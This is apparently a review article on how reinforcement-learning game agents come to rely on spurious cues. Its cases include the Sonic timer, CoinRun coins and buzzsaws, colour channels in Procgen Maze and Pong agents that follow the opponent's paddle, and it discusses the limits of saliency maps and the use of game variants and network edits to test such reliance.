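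The experiment also doesn't measure how much a trained agent relies on the timer, because the agents with and without the scoreboard were trained separately. Covering the digits only after training would test this more directly, but the agent might play badly just because it had never seen a black rectangle there. Showing a wrong time instead would avoid the rectangle.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) similarly recommends removing the score display from Atari frames before testing networks that learn to predict reward from them. It also found that saliency predicted how sensitive these networks were to changes in the game, but not whether their predictions would still lead to the right behaviour after those changes.

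### A model with two copies of the state

To study the problem without the complications of a real game, Song and colleagues split what the agent observes into two parts:

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the underlying state, such as the positions of the objects, and θ identifies the level. The function f is the same in every level and represents things like the character, monsters and items. The function g_θ varies by level and represents things like the background, and h combines the two into one observation.

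The rules and rewards are the same in every level of this model, so a policy that ignores g earns the same reward in each one. Any drop in reward on a new level must come from how the agent responds to g. Song and colleagues call this **observational overfitting**. They also require g to track the agent's progress, unlike benchmarks that put unrelated videos behind a game.

Sonic fits the model only loosely because the layout of its levels changes too. The timer is hard to classify because the game draws it the same way in every level. It behaves like part of g, however, because the same reading corresponds to a different situation in each level.

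The researchers first applied the model to a linear control problem, in which the agent tries to keep a state close to zero. The observation contains two transformed copies of the state. The first transformation is the same in every level, while the second is random for each level. Each copy contains everything the agent needs, so it can use either in training.

A version with a single number shows why this causes trouble. Let the agent observe s and ws, where w is 1 in some levels and −1 in others. It chooses the action

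a = k₁s + k₂ws

and the next state is s + a, so the best action is always −s. If every training level has w = 1, any weights with k₁ + k₂ = −1 are perfect in training:

| k₁ | k₂ | Action when w = 1 | Action when w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −s | −s |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −s | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −s | s |

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If both weights start at zero, they always change by the same amount because the two copies are equally useful, so training ends in the second row. In a level with w = −1, this agent's two halves cancel and it does nothing. Training on both kinds of level would lead to the first row, the only one that works in both.

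A perturbation map of the second agent would give the two copies equal scores, because erasing either one halves the action. The map would be accurate, but nobody could tell from a training level alone which copy was safe to use.

Song and colleagues prove that a gap between training and test performance must exist in a one-step version of the problem if the weights start at random values. Gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on the training level's g. In experiments on the full problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of values in g. Adding more linear layers reduced the gap, even though these layers don't let the network compute anything new.

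The design of the network also matters for images. In another test, convolutional networks received only the output of g, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA managed 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2. A bigger network is therefore not necessarily more likely to learn level-specific cues.

### Attribution inside a CoinRun agent

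*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simpler platform game. The character starts at the far left of a computer-generated level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and the only reward is for reaching the coin.

Hilton and colleagues used the original version of CoinRun, which paints two small squares in the top-left corner of each frame. Their shades of grey show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. Like the timer in Sonic, the squares are a small display separate from the scene, but an agent needs to know its speed to judge a jump, so a highlight on them would be no reason for suspicion. The later version by Cobbe and colleagues leaves the squares out, which makes the game much harder.

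The agent received one 64 × 64 colour frame at a time and had no memory. After about 2 billion time steps of training with PPO, it failed fewer than 1% of levels. Its state value is essentially the estimated probability of reaching the coin, reduced slightly the longer the agent takes to get there.

Instead of assigning importance to pixels, Hilton and colleagues assigned it to a hidden layer:

1. They passed a frame through the first three of the network's five convolutional layers. The third layer produces 32 numbers, called channels, for each location.
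2. They used integrated gradients to divide the state value among these numbers. The baseline was a layer in which every number was zero.
3. They grouped the channels into a few features with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that finds patterns which add up to the original data. Most of the resulting features were close to a single channel.
4. They looked at the frames that activated each feature most strongly and gave it a label, such as "coin" or "buzzsaw obstacle".
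5. They drew the scores over the game screen, with a different colour for each feature. These colours have nothing to do with the colours in the game.

Scoring a hidden layer lets a black enemy receive a high score if it activates a channel, which a black pixel baseline does not allow. But a channel that becomes inactive when an enemy appears will still score zero, no matter how informative that inactivity is.

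A positive score raises the state value and a negative one lowers it, so coins should usually be positive and enemies negative. In one frame, however, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one location and a negative one right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations between objects cause this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The linear control problem has the same ambiguity, since many combinations of weights give the same result in training.

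The labels can also be incomplete. The "coin" feature responded strongly to the horizontal speed square when it was white, meaning the character was moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in that corner, so later layers could treat the same channel differently depending on location.

### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when the agent's expectations were unusually far from what happened next. They found two cases in which it seemed to mistake one thing for another:

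- **A false coin.** A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall. The state value rose from 95% to 98%, and the map marked the shape as a coin.
- **A false buzzsaw.** The character was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. The value fell from 94% to 85%. A real buzzsaw was also on screen, but most of the drop came from the character.

Each error lasted one time step and did not affect the agent's behaviour. The errors could be colour confounds, because Hilton and colleagues think the network recognises objects from small arrangements of pixels, and its early layers seemed mostly to have memorised colour combinations. But the false coin also had a coin-like curve and stood beside a wall, as real coins do. Redrawing the shape in blue, or moving it away from the wall, would have shown which of these features mattered.

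### Blinding the agent to one obstacle

To check their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that the next layer no longer received a chosen feature. If v is the list of channel weights that defines the feature, the edit multiplies the activations by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I leaves everything unchanged and the second term removes whatever lies along v. For a layer with three channels, if v is (1, 0, 0), activations of (5, 2, 1) become (0, 2, 1). The researchers built this step into the next layer's weights, so the edit applied to every frame.

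They made one network less sensitive to buzzsaws and another less sensitive to enemies moving left. They also ran the original network in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. Each test covered 10,000 levels, and the table shows the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure:

| Test | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
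| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had little effect on other failures. This is much stronger evidence than the saliency map alone that the feature detects buzzsaws. If it had merely responded to high contrast, removing it should have given the agent trouble with other objects too.

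Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. The result of the second edit is less clear, because failures from enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97. The researchers note that enemies can change direction, which may explain the increase, because the agent could miss an enemy moving left that then turned just before the collision.

### Hiding an object or removing the response to it

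In the same agent, hiding the buzzsaws raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the labelled buzzsaw feature raised it by 12.39, or 39% as much. Further editing raised this to only about 50% without damaging other abilities, so the network must have had ways to detect buzzsaws besides the labelled feature.

An edit to the network can therefore underestimate how much an agent relies on an object. Hiding the object blocks every visual route, but it cannot show whether a particular network feature is labelled correctly. It also requires the game to draw a plausible scene without the object, and a black rectangle over a scoreboard isn't plausible unless the agent trained with it.

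Editing the model leaves the frame unchanged, but the researcher needs access to the weights and must already have found the feature. If a channel encodes two features, as one may for coins and speed, editing it can disrupt both.

Performance on new levels helps to distinguish useful features from spurious ones. The CoinRun agent did worse without its buzzsaw feature because buzzsaws are dangerous in every level. The Sonic agents did better on new levels when they trained without the scoreboard. A researcher could combine these methods by finding the features that respond to Sonic's timer, removing them from a trained agent and testing it on training levels and new ones. If the timer is a spurious feature, the agent's reward should fall on the training levels but not on the new ones.

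### Do varied levels make features easier to interpret?

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only after training on many game levels, and mostly in the layer that detected objects. CoinRun randomises where objects go, but draws them from a small set of pictures and follows the same few rules in every level. The researchers therefore proposed the **diversity hypothesis**, which states that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. Otherwise, the network can succeed by memorising details that mean nothing to a person.

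To test this, they trained two networks for each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features in each network by whether they consistently marked the same objects and whether their effect on the state value made sense. The figures below are averages across the networks and, for interpretability, the two researchers:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
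|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training success rates barely distinguished them. In a network trained on 100 levels, the state value rose smoothly during each attempt, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues suspect that it had memorised how long each level would take. This resembles what Song and colleagues described in Sonic.

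The judgements were subjective, and the two researchers gave one of the 100-level networks scores of 52.5% and 8.75%. They did not know the number of levels but could sometimes guess it from the smoothness of the value graph. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Another of their experiments fits it less well. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate particular features, but got only clouds of colour. Retraining the agent with more varied pictures of objects did not help. They suggest that visual variety may matter only if the task requires the agent to deal with it.

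Factors other than diversity also influence generalisation. Song and colleagues trained many kinds of image network on the same 100 CoinRun levels. The networks that scored the full 10 points in training scored between 3.0 and 6.5 in testing.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun's level generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so even 100,000 levels never show it anywhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The same researchers also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it did the same.

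In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The agents in the 2021 experiments did respond somewhat to the coin, since they missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one.

The positive scores for coins on Hilton and colleagues' maps don't show that the agent was trying to collect them. A coin and the wall behind it always appeared together in training, so the network could use either to estimate the agent's chances of success. The maps also explain the state value, not the policy. Removing the coin feature might not have shown whether the agent was pursuing the coin in ordinary levels, because an agent that keeps running right will reach it anyway.

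Changing the coin's position during training breaks the link. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. Adding thousands of layouts while keeping the coin's position fixed had not achieved this.

### More recent work

Hilton and colleagues also asked whether agents could be trained to be easier to interpret without playing worse. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) encourages networks to use fewer connections, so that groups of units with a shared function are easier to find. In a version of Pong, every network trained at one strong setting of this encouragement still averaged the maximum score of 21. These agents received the positions of the paddles and ball and the ball's velocity as numbers, so the result does not show whether the approach would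 help with colours or backgrounds.

In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandey (2025) instead compared five agents by how widely their saliency maps spread and how quickly the maps changed. Such measures can show that two agents use the screen differently, but not whether a widely spread map covers obstacles or clouds.

The 2026 Crafter study by Naderi and colleagues shows that varying the levels does not remove every progress cue. Each episode had a new map, yet the agent used its inventory to estimate how much reward remained. In Song and colleagues' model, the inventory belongs to f. It relates to the remaining achievements in the same way on every map, so an agent that relies on it can still do well on a new one.

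## Yellow lines and red gems: agents that find the goal by a colour channel

Moving the coin in CoinRun separated an object from its usual position. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues also separated an object's colour from its shape. They trained an agent in Procgen's Maze game to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a random place in each maze. For the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match the colour of its old goal or the shape, but not both.

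The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes in which the only way to the gem led through the red line. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than shape. If the designer wanted it to collect lines, this is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend.

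Every goal object in training was both yellow and a line, so the reward did not determine whether the agent should seek yellow objects or lines. Colour is therefore a spurious feature here only if the designer intended the agent to seek lines.

### A maze in which the agent can see both objects

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, began with the original code and found that lines and gems were sometimes missing from the images the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, which have 25 × 25 squares, each square is then only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, lines vanished completely about half the time and gems about 20% of the time.

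This weakens the original result but probably does not explain all of it. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent with no preference goes to the visible object when there is only one and otherwise picks at random. Only the gem is visible in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of mazes, and only the line in 10%. The agent would split the other 50% evenly, so it would choose the gem 65% of the time, well short of 89%.

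Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game to remove the problem:

- Every maze had 5 × 5 squares and no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.
- They redrew the lines and gems in eight pure colours, with each colour channel at either 0 or 255. In the original, the yellow gem and the yellow line were slightly different shades.
- Reaching either object ended the test episode.

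Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The researchers trained more than 1,000 agents and ran over 10 million test episodes. Within each set-up, they changed only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels.

The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 new levels for every pair of objects. An agent's preference is how often it reached one object before the other. When one of the objects was invisible, agents still stepped on it by accident about 20% of the time, so a rate of 80% counts as a full preference. To check that an agent could still navigate, they also measured how long it took to reach either object. Trained agents averaged 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

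| Goal in training | Background | Agents | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 | Most chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 | Red and green lines gave similar results against the gem |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 | Red and green lines again gave similar results, but many more agents navigated badly |
| Red line | Black | 100 | Agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem |
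| Red line | Grey | 100 | Many more agents navigated badly |
| White line | Black | 512 | Some patterns of choice appeared in only one or two agents |

The green line is the surprising case. Like the red line, it has the same shape as the training goal but a different colour. If agents simply preferred colour to shape, they should have ignored both lines.

### What one channel contains

The agent has no separate input for yellow, only the red, green and blue channels. On a black background, where all three channels are zero, the objects look like this:

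| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| White gem | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

An agent that uses only the green channel can find the yellow line in every training maze. To this agent, the white gem is as bright as the yellow line, and the red line is invisible. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it goes to the gem because it can't see the line, and an observer would conclude that it prefers colour.

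If the red line is replaced with a green one, the gem and the line are equally bright in the green channel and differ there only in shape. If the agent has learned anything about the shape of its goal, it will go to the line, and the observer will conclude that it prefers shape, even though the agent is the same in both tests. An agent that uses only the red channel would give the opposite results.

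Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that agents detect the goal through a particular colour channel, that the choice of channel is arbitrary, and that this explains most of the apparent conflict between colour and shape. But the channel cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because an agent that consistently chooses the line when both objects are equally bright in its channel must also be somewhat sensitive to shape.

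The difference between red and green lines on textured backgrounds probably came from the textures, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels. This could make the goal easier to pick out in one channel than in another. A yellow line can even show up in the blue channel, as a dark shape on a bluish background. The difference between red and green lines largely disappeared on a plain black background.

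The researchers then offered the agents trained on black backgrounds a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Agents that favoured the green line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as they should if they relied on the green channel. Preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in that choice (R² = 0.56).

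This correlation supports the channel explanation fairly well, but both tests include the red line. Agents that avoided red lines for some other reason, such as mistaking them for walls, would produce the same correlation. The channel explanation clearly doesn't fit one agent, which preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It could not have made the second choice using only the green channel, so it had probably learned something about shape.

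A red line on a black background appears in only one colour channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no variation among agents trained on one. Yet about half of these agents chose a yellow line over a red gem, and about half chose the gem. The researchers don't explain why.

One possible reason is that agents differ in how they respond to a channel that the goal never used. The yellow line and the red gem are equally bright in the red channel, but the line is also bright in the green channel. In other tests, these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they actively avoided the green or blue line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that the agents may have treated it as a wall. If some agents also avoided the yellow line because of its green, they would have gone to the gem.

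### What a merged saliency map hides

Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the channels from the agents' choices, without drawing saliency maps. An ordinary map would have helped them little, because most methods give each pixel one score for all three channels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which introduced gradient saliency maps for image classifiers, kept the largest absolute derivative among the channels. The standard version in *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) adds up the absolute derivatives instead. Methods that black out or blur part of the image also change all three channels at once.

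Suppose four agents are trained to reach a yellow line on a black background, and each has an output that rises from 0 to 1 when it detects the goal. The table shows how far that output falls when a researcher blacks out the line or sets one of its channels to zero:

| How the agent detects the goal | Black patch | Red removed | Green removed | Blue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green channel only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
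| Red channel only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of red and green | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whichever of red and green is brighter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The black patch produces the same map for all four agents. That map is correct, because every agent relies on the line, but it does not show that they will behave differently when the line changes colour. Separate maps for each channel distinguish the first three agents.

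The fourth agent shows a weakness of per-channel maps. It can use either red or green, so removing only one has no effect and both channels score zero. SARFA has the same problem with an enemy that an agent can recognise by either colour or shape. The maps would also miss an agent that looks for green without blue, since the line has no blue to remove. To detect this, a researcher would have to add blue, which turns the line white.

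Removing red from a yellow line on a black background turns the line green, so a separate saliency map for each colour channel works as a recolouring test. It measures how the network's output changes for one frame, whereas drawing a green line in the game shows where the agent goes over thousands of episodes. Recolouring the line in the game also leaves a textured background unchanged, but removing red from a square patch would change the texture around the line.

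*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) criticises LIME and RISE for showing only whether a pixel matters and ignoring its colour. It extends RISE to produce colour-aware maps, which could be useful for tasks such as recognising traffic signs. When a map has both positive and negative scores, they can cancel out if the colour channels are added together. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks with a Synthetic Dataset* (2020) found that one method, Guided GradCAM, gave negative values in the green and blue channels. If the goal scored 0.6 in red and −0.6 in green, it would be blank on the merged map, even though the agent used both channels.

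### The same training with a different seed

In the yellow-line experiments, two agents that differed only in their random seed could perform equally well in training and then choose different objects in the test. Each agent's preference was measured over 1,000 levels, with a sampling error of at most about 1.6 percentage points, so large differences between agents are not due to chance in the test.

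To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in every channel, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored blue. One agent navigated well and had no colour preference in any test. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

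The researchers say such outliers occur at a rate of about 1 in 500. But this is based on a single case in 512, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. They also searched the data for unusual agents in many ways, so it isn't surprising that they found some.

This variation also limits what a saliency map of one trained agent can show. A per-channel map might correctly show that an agent relies on green, but another agent from the same training procedure might rely on red. A claim about the procedure therefore requires maps or tests of agents trained with many different seeds.

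### When shape matters more

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found almost the opposite of the original Maze result. Their agents learned to reach coloured shapes in 8 × 8 mazes, and shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour did. The training goals were black, red or blue crosses, diamonds, plus signs or rings. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, sometimes with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

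They fitted a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model assigns each feature a strength, which reflects how much training on that feature affects later choices:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus sign | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Black | 1.59 |

Three of the four shapes are stronger than any colour, but the diamond is weaker than red or blue. The model also has a number for each pair of features, which measures how far training on one raises or lowers the value of the other. In a simplified form, it predicts the value of a new object as a share of the value of the training goal:

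share = (sum of the numbers linking the new object's features to the goal's) / (the same sum for the goal with itself)

For an agent trained on a red diamond, the numbers for a red plus sign are 4.52 (red with red), 0.35 (red with diamond), 0.59 (plus with red) and 0.90 (plus with diamond), which add up to 6.36. The sum for the red diamond with itself is 8.72, so the red plus sign keeps 73% of the goal's value. The same calculation gives these predictions for other objects:

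| Training goal | Same colour, new shape (red plus sign) | Same shape, new colour (blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 73% | 42% |
| Red cross | 29% | 63% |

The model therefore predicts that the first agent will follow colour and the second will follow shape. The simplified form assumes that every value starts at zero and that training runs until the values settle, but the real agents behaved as predicted. The agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects, and the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses.

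Black influenced agents less than any other feature of a training goal. The maze walls were also black, so an agent could not find a black goal by colour alone, and agents trained on black goals generalised by shape. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Colour already identified the new goal, so there was little need to learn its shape.

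Brown and Young attribute the general advantage of shape to convolutional networks, which also tend to favour shape in image classification. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so this cannot explain why the two studies disagree. The studies differ in the network's design, the size of the objects in the agent's image and the shapes and colours of the goals, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history. They argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this, which is reasonable for the averages but less so for individual agents.

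The red, green and blue objects in the study each use a single channel, so the study cannot distinguish a preference for a colour from reliance on a channel. Adding yellow objects, which combine red and green, would help. An agent that had learned to reach red objects through the red channel should also go to yellow ones, unless the added green made it avoid them.

In the maze experiments, most agents trained to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds choose a yellow gem over a red line. Changing the line to green, the goal to a cross, or sometimes only the random seed can reverse this choice, so the claim that agents "prefer colour to shape" is too general. An agent trained on greyscale frames has only one channel, so it could not vary in this way.

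### Making the intended cue necessary

To train an agent to collect lines, the designer has to separate shape from colour in the training levels, for example by including rewarded lines of many colours and unrewarded yellow gems. Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents go for it much more often, but they did not run the equivalent test for colour in Maze.

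A test of such a remedy should also check whether the agent is still capable, as the maze studies did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by measuring how well agents achieve the unintended goal. In a game that rewards opening chests, for example, an agent that earns little reward but collects many keys can navigate well but is pursuing the wrong goal.

Giving the agent a list of objects instead of pixels makes colour less important, but doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right goal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found that colour changes had very little effect on object-based Atari agents, but most gameplay changes still made them fail.

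## Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

An agent that works from a list of objects can ignore colour and still rely on the wrong object. In Atari Pong, the agent controls the right-hand paddle and the game controls the opponent's paddle on the left. The opponent keeps moving towards the ball's height, so its paddle shows roughly how high the ball is. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

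### A rule in a decision tree

The researchers discovered this in an agent of their own design, the SCoBot (successive concept bottleneck agent). A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes on only quantities a person can name. A SCoBot chooses its actions as follows:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
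2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A decision tree picks the action through a series of tests on these quantities. To build the tree, the researchers first train a small neural network with PPO and then fit a tree that imitates it.

A person can follow the tests that led to any action. In Skiing, for example, one agent turned right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally. In Pong, the agent chose its actions based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

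Delfosse and colleagues then had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every 10 frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal. The correlation is probably lower against a strong player, whose steep shots the opponent can't keep up with. But the opponent falls behind while the ball is flying towards it, and the agent mainly needs the ball's height when the ball is coming back.

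The researchers tested the agents with the opponent invisible but still playing. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. In the ordinary game, SCoBots averaged 17.2 and PPO agents using a convolutional network on greyscale frames averaged 16.4. With the opponent hidden, both kinds scored about the same as random play, and DQN agents' scores dropped similarly.

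Hiding the opponent's paddle gives a pixel agent a screen it never saw in training, so it is not a clean test of whether the agent relies on the paddle. Another variant keeps the screen looking normal but makes the opponent stop after returning the ball and move again only once the player has hit it. The opponent's height therefore no longer tracks the ball as it approaches the player. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 in the original game to −12.6 in this variant, roughly a 21–8 defeat. Agents trained on the variant reached 18.1, so it is not too hard to learn. People who had practised the original game played badly in both versions, but they did no worse in the variant (−12.2) than in the original (−13.7).

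### Why the maps raised no suspicion

Saliency maps of the PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a viewer would expect of a good player. The opponent's paddle is relevant to reward, because a player scores by sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it. Its use is spurious only when the agent relies on it as a substitute for the ball's height. The opponent's paddle may be bright whether an agent steers by the ball and aims away from the opponent or steers by the opponent's paddle, so a saliency map can't distinguish the two.

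*HackAtari* concludes that saliency maps are not enough to detect this problem and that researchers need to modify the game. The results support this. The concept-bottleneck paper goes further and questions whether such maps are faithful to the agent at all, but this does not follow, because a map that marks the opponent's paddle is correct if the agent uses that paddle.

Nor do the low scores prove that the pixel agents ignored the ball. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to a weighted average of two heights:

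target = (1 − p) × ball + p × opponent

The player's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so the agent misses if its target is off by more than about 8 pixels. The table shows the error when the ball and the opponent are 2 pixels apart, as they might be in ordinary play, and when they are 60 pixels apart because the opponent has stopped:

| Weight on the opponent (p) | Error in ordinary play | Error with a stopped opponent |
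|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 0.2 | 0.4 pixels | 12 pixels |
| 0.5 | 1 pixel | 30 pixels |
| 0.9 | 1.8 pixels | 54 pixels |

All four agents catch the ball in ordinary play, but only the first still catches it when the opponent stops moving. An agent that relies mostly on the ball can therefore fail the test, and a saliency map that marks both objects would be accurate for that agent. The real PPO agents did better than random players, who scored −20.1 in this variant, so they may have made some use of the ball. They could also have won the extra points from flat shots, which arrive at nearly the height where the opponent stopped.

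### Deleting the opponent

A SCoBot receives a list of named objects, so a person can remove one. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list, along with every relation that involved it. The resulting agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. They won with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching, which did not require knowing where it was.

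The researchers also removed the objects' colours, which are irrelevant in Pong. The same edit would be harmful in Ms. Pac-Man, where colour distinguishes dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones. The person making the edit has to know which information the game requires.

Another remedy left the opponent in the list and gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. According to the paper, these agents did not rely on the opponent either. The extra reward also made early learning easier, with a beginner agent hitting a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

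An ordinary pixel agent has no list to edit, and building one requires a reliable object extractor. The SCoBots took their objects from the console's memory, which has almost no errors. When the researchers made the extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors to the positions, versions that used a neural network instead of a tree still learned comparable policies in eight of nine games. Mazes are harder because a list of separate objects does not describe where the corridors lead.

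### Changed colours and changed behaviour

The version of Pong with the stopping opponent comes from HackAtari, whose first release had 50 variants of 16 games. One variant of Freeway, for instance, turns every car black by setting to zero the ten console memory cells that hold the cars' colours.

A variant that changes only colours tests whether the agent depends on particular shades. In the 2024 experiments, giving all the Freeway cars one colour lowered the PPO agents' score from 31.4 to 24.6, while human scores rose from 21.7 to 29.3. Giving all the cars the same speed, with the original colours, lowered the PPO score more, to 20.4.

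For the larger 2025 release, Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms. The table gives scores in the original game and in the variant for three of them:

| Game and change | Type of change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player's boxer red | Colour | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | Colour | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, all cars black | Colour | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
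| River Raid, new palette | Colour | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Pong, opponent stops | Behaviour | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | Behaviour | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | Behaviour | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Some of the colour changes harmed the agents' performance as much as the changes in behaviour did. In the original Boxing, the player's boxer is white and the opponent is black. The PPO agents received greyscale frames, in which pure red is fairly dark, so a red boxer would look much more like the opponent. This may be why the agents failed, although the paper does not test it.

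The Breakout result is more surprising because the change is so small. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, describe the altered paddle as only "a little redder" than normal. Turning all the bricks red did not hurt the PPO agents' performance, so these agents depend on the shade of some objects much more than others.

The choice of new colours matters too. In the object-centric attention study, two of three alternative palettes for the game River Raid cut a PPO agent's score from 7,849 to below 500, but the third only reduced it to 5,759. Testing only one new palette can therefore make an agent seem robust or helpless, depending on the colours chosen. Reporting each object's luminance before and after the change would make such results easier to interpret.

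People scored higher on the recoloured versions of Boxing and Breakout than on the originals. They always played the recoloured version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice, but the changes did not make the games much harder for them.

The behaviour variants provide less consistent evidence of shortcuts. Kangaroo agents earn many of their points by punching monkeys, so removing the enemies removes those points. In the 2024 experiments, even PPO agents trained on the enemy-free version scored zero. The collapse in score is therefore weak evidence about which objects the agents relied on. They may simply never have learned the longer route to the remaining rewards.

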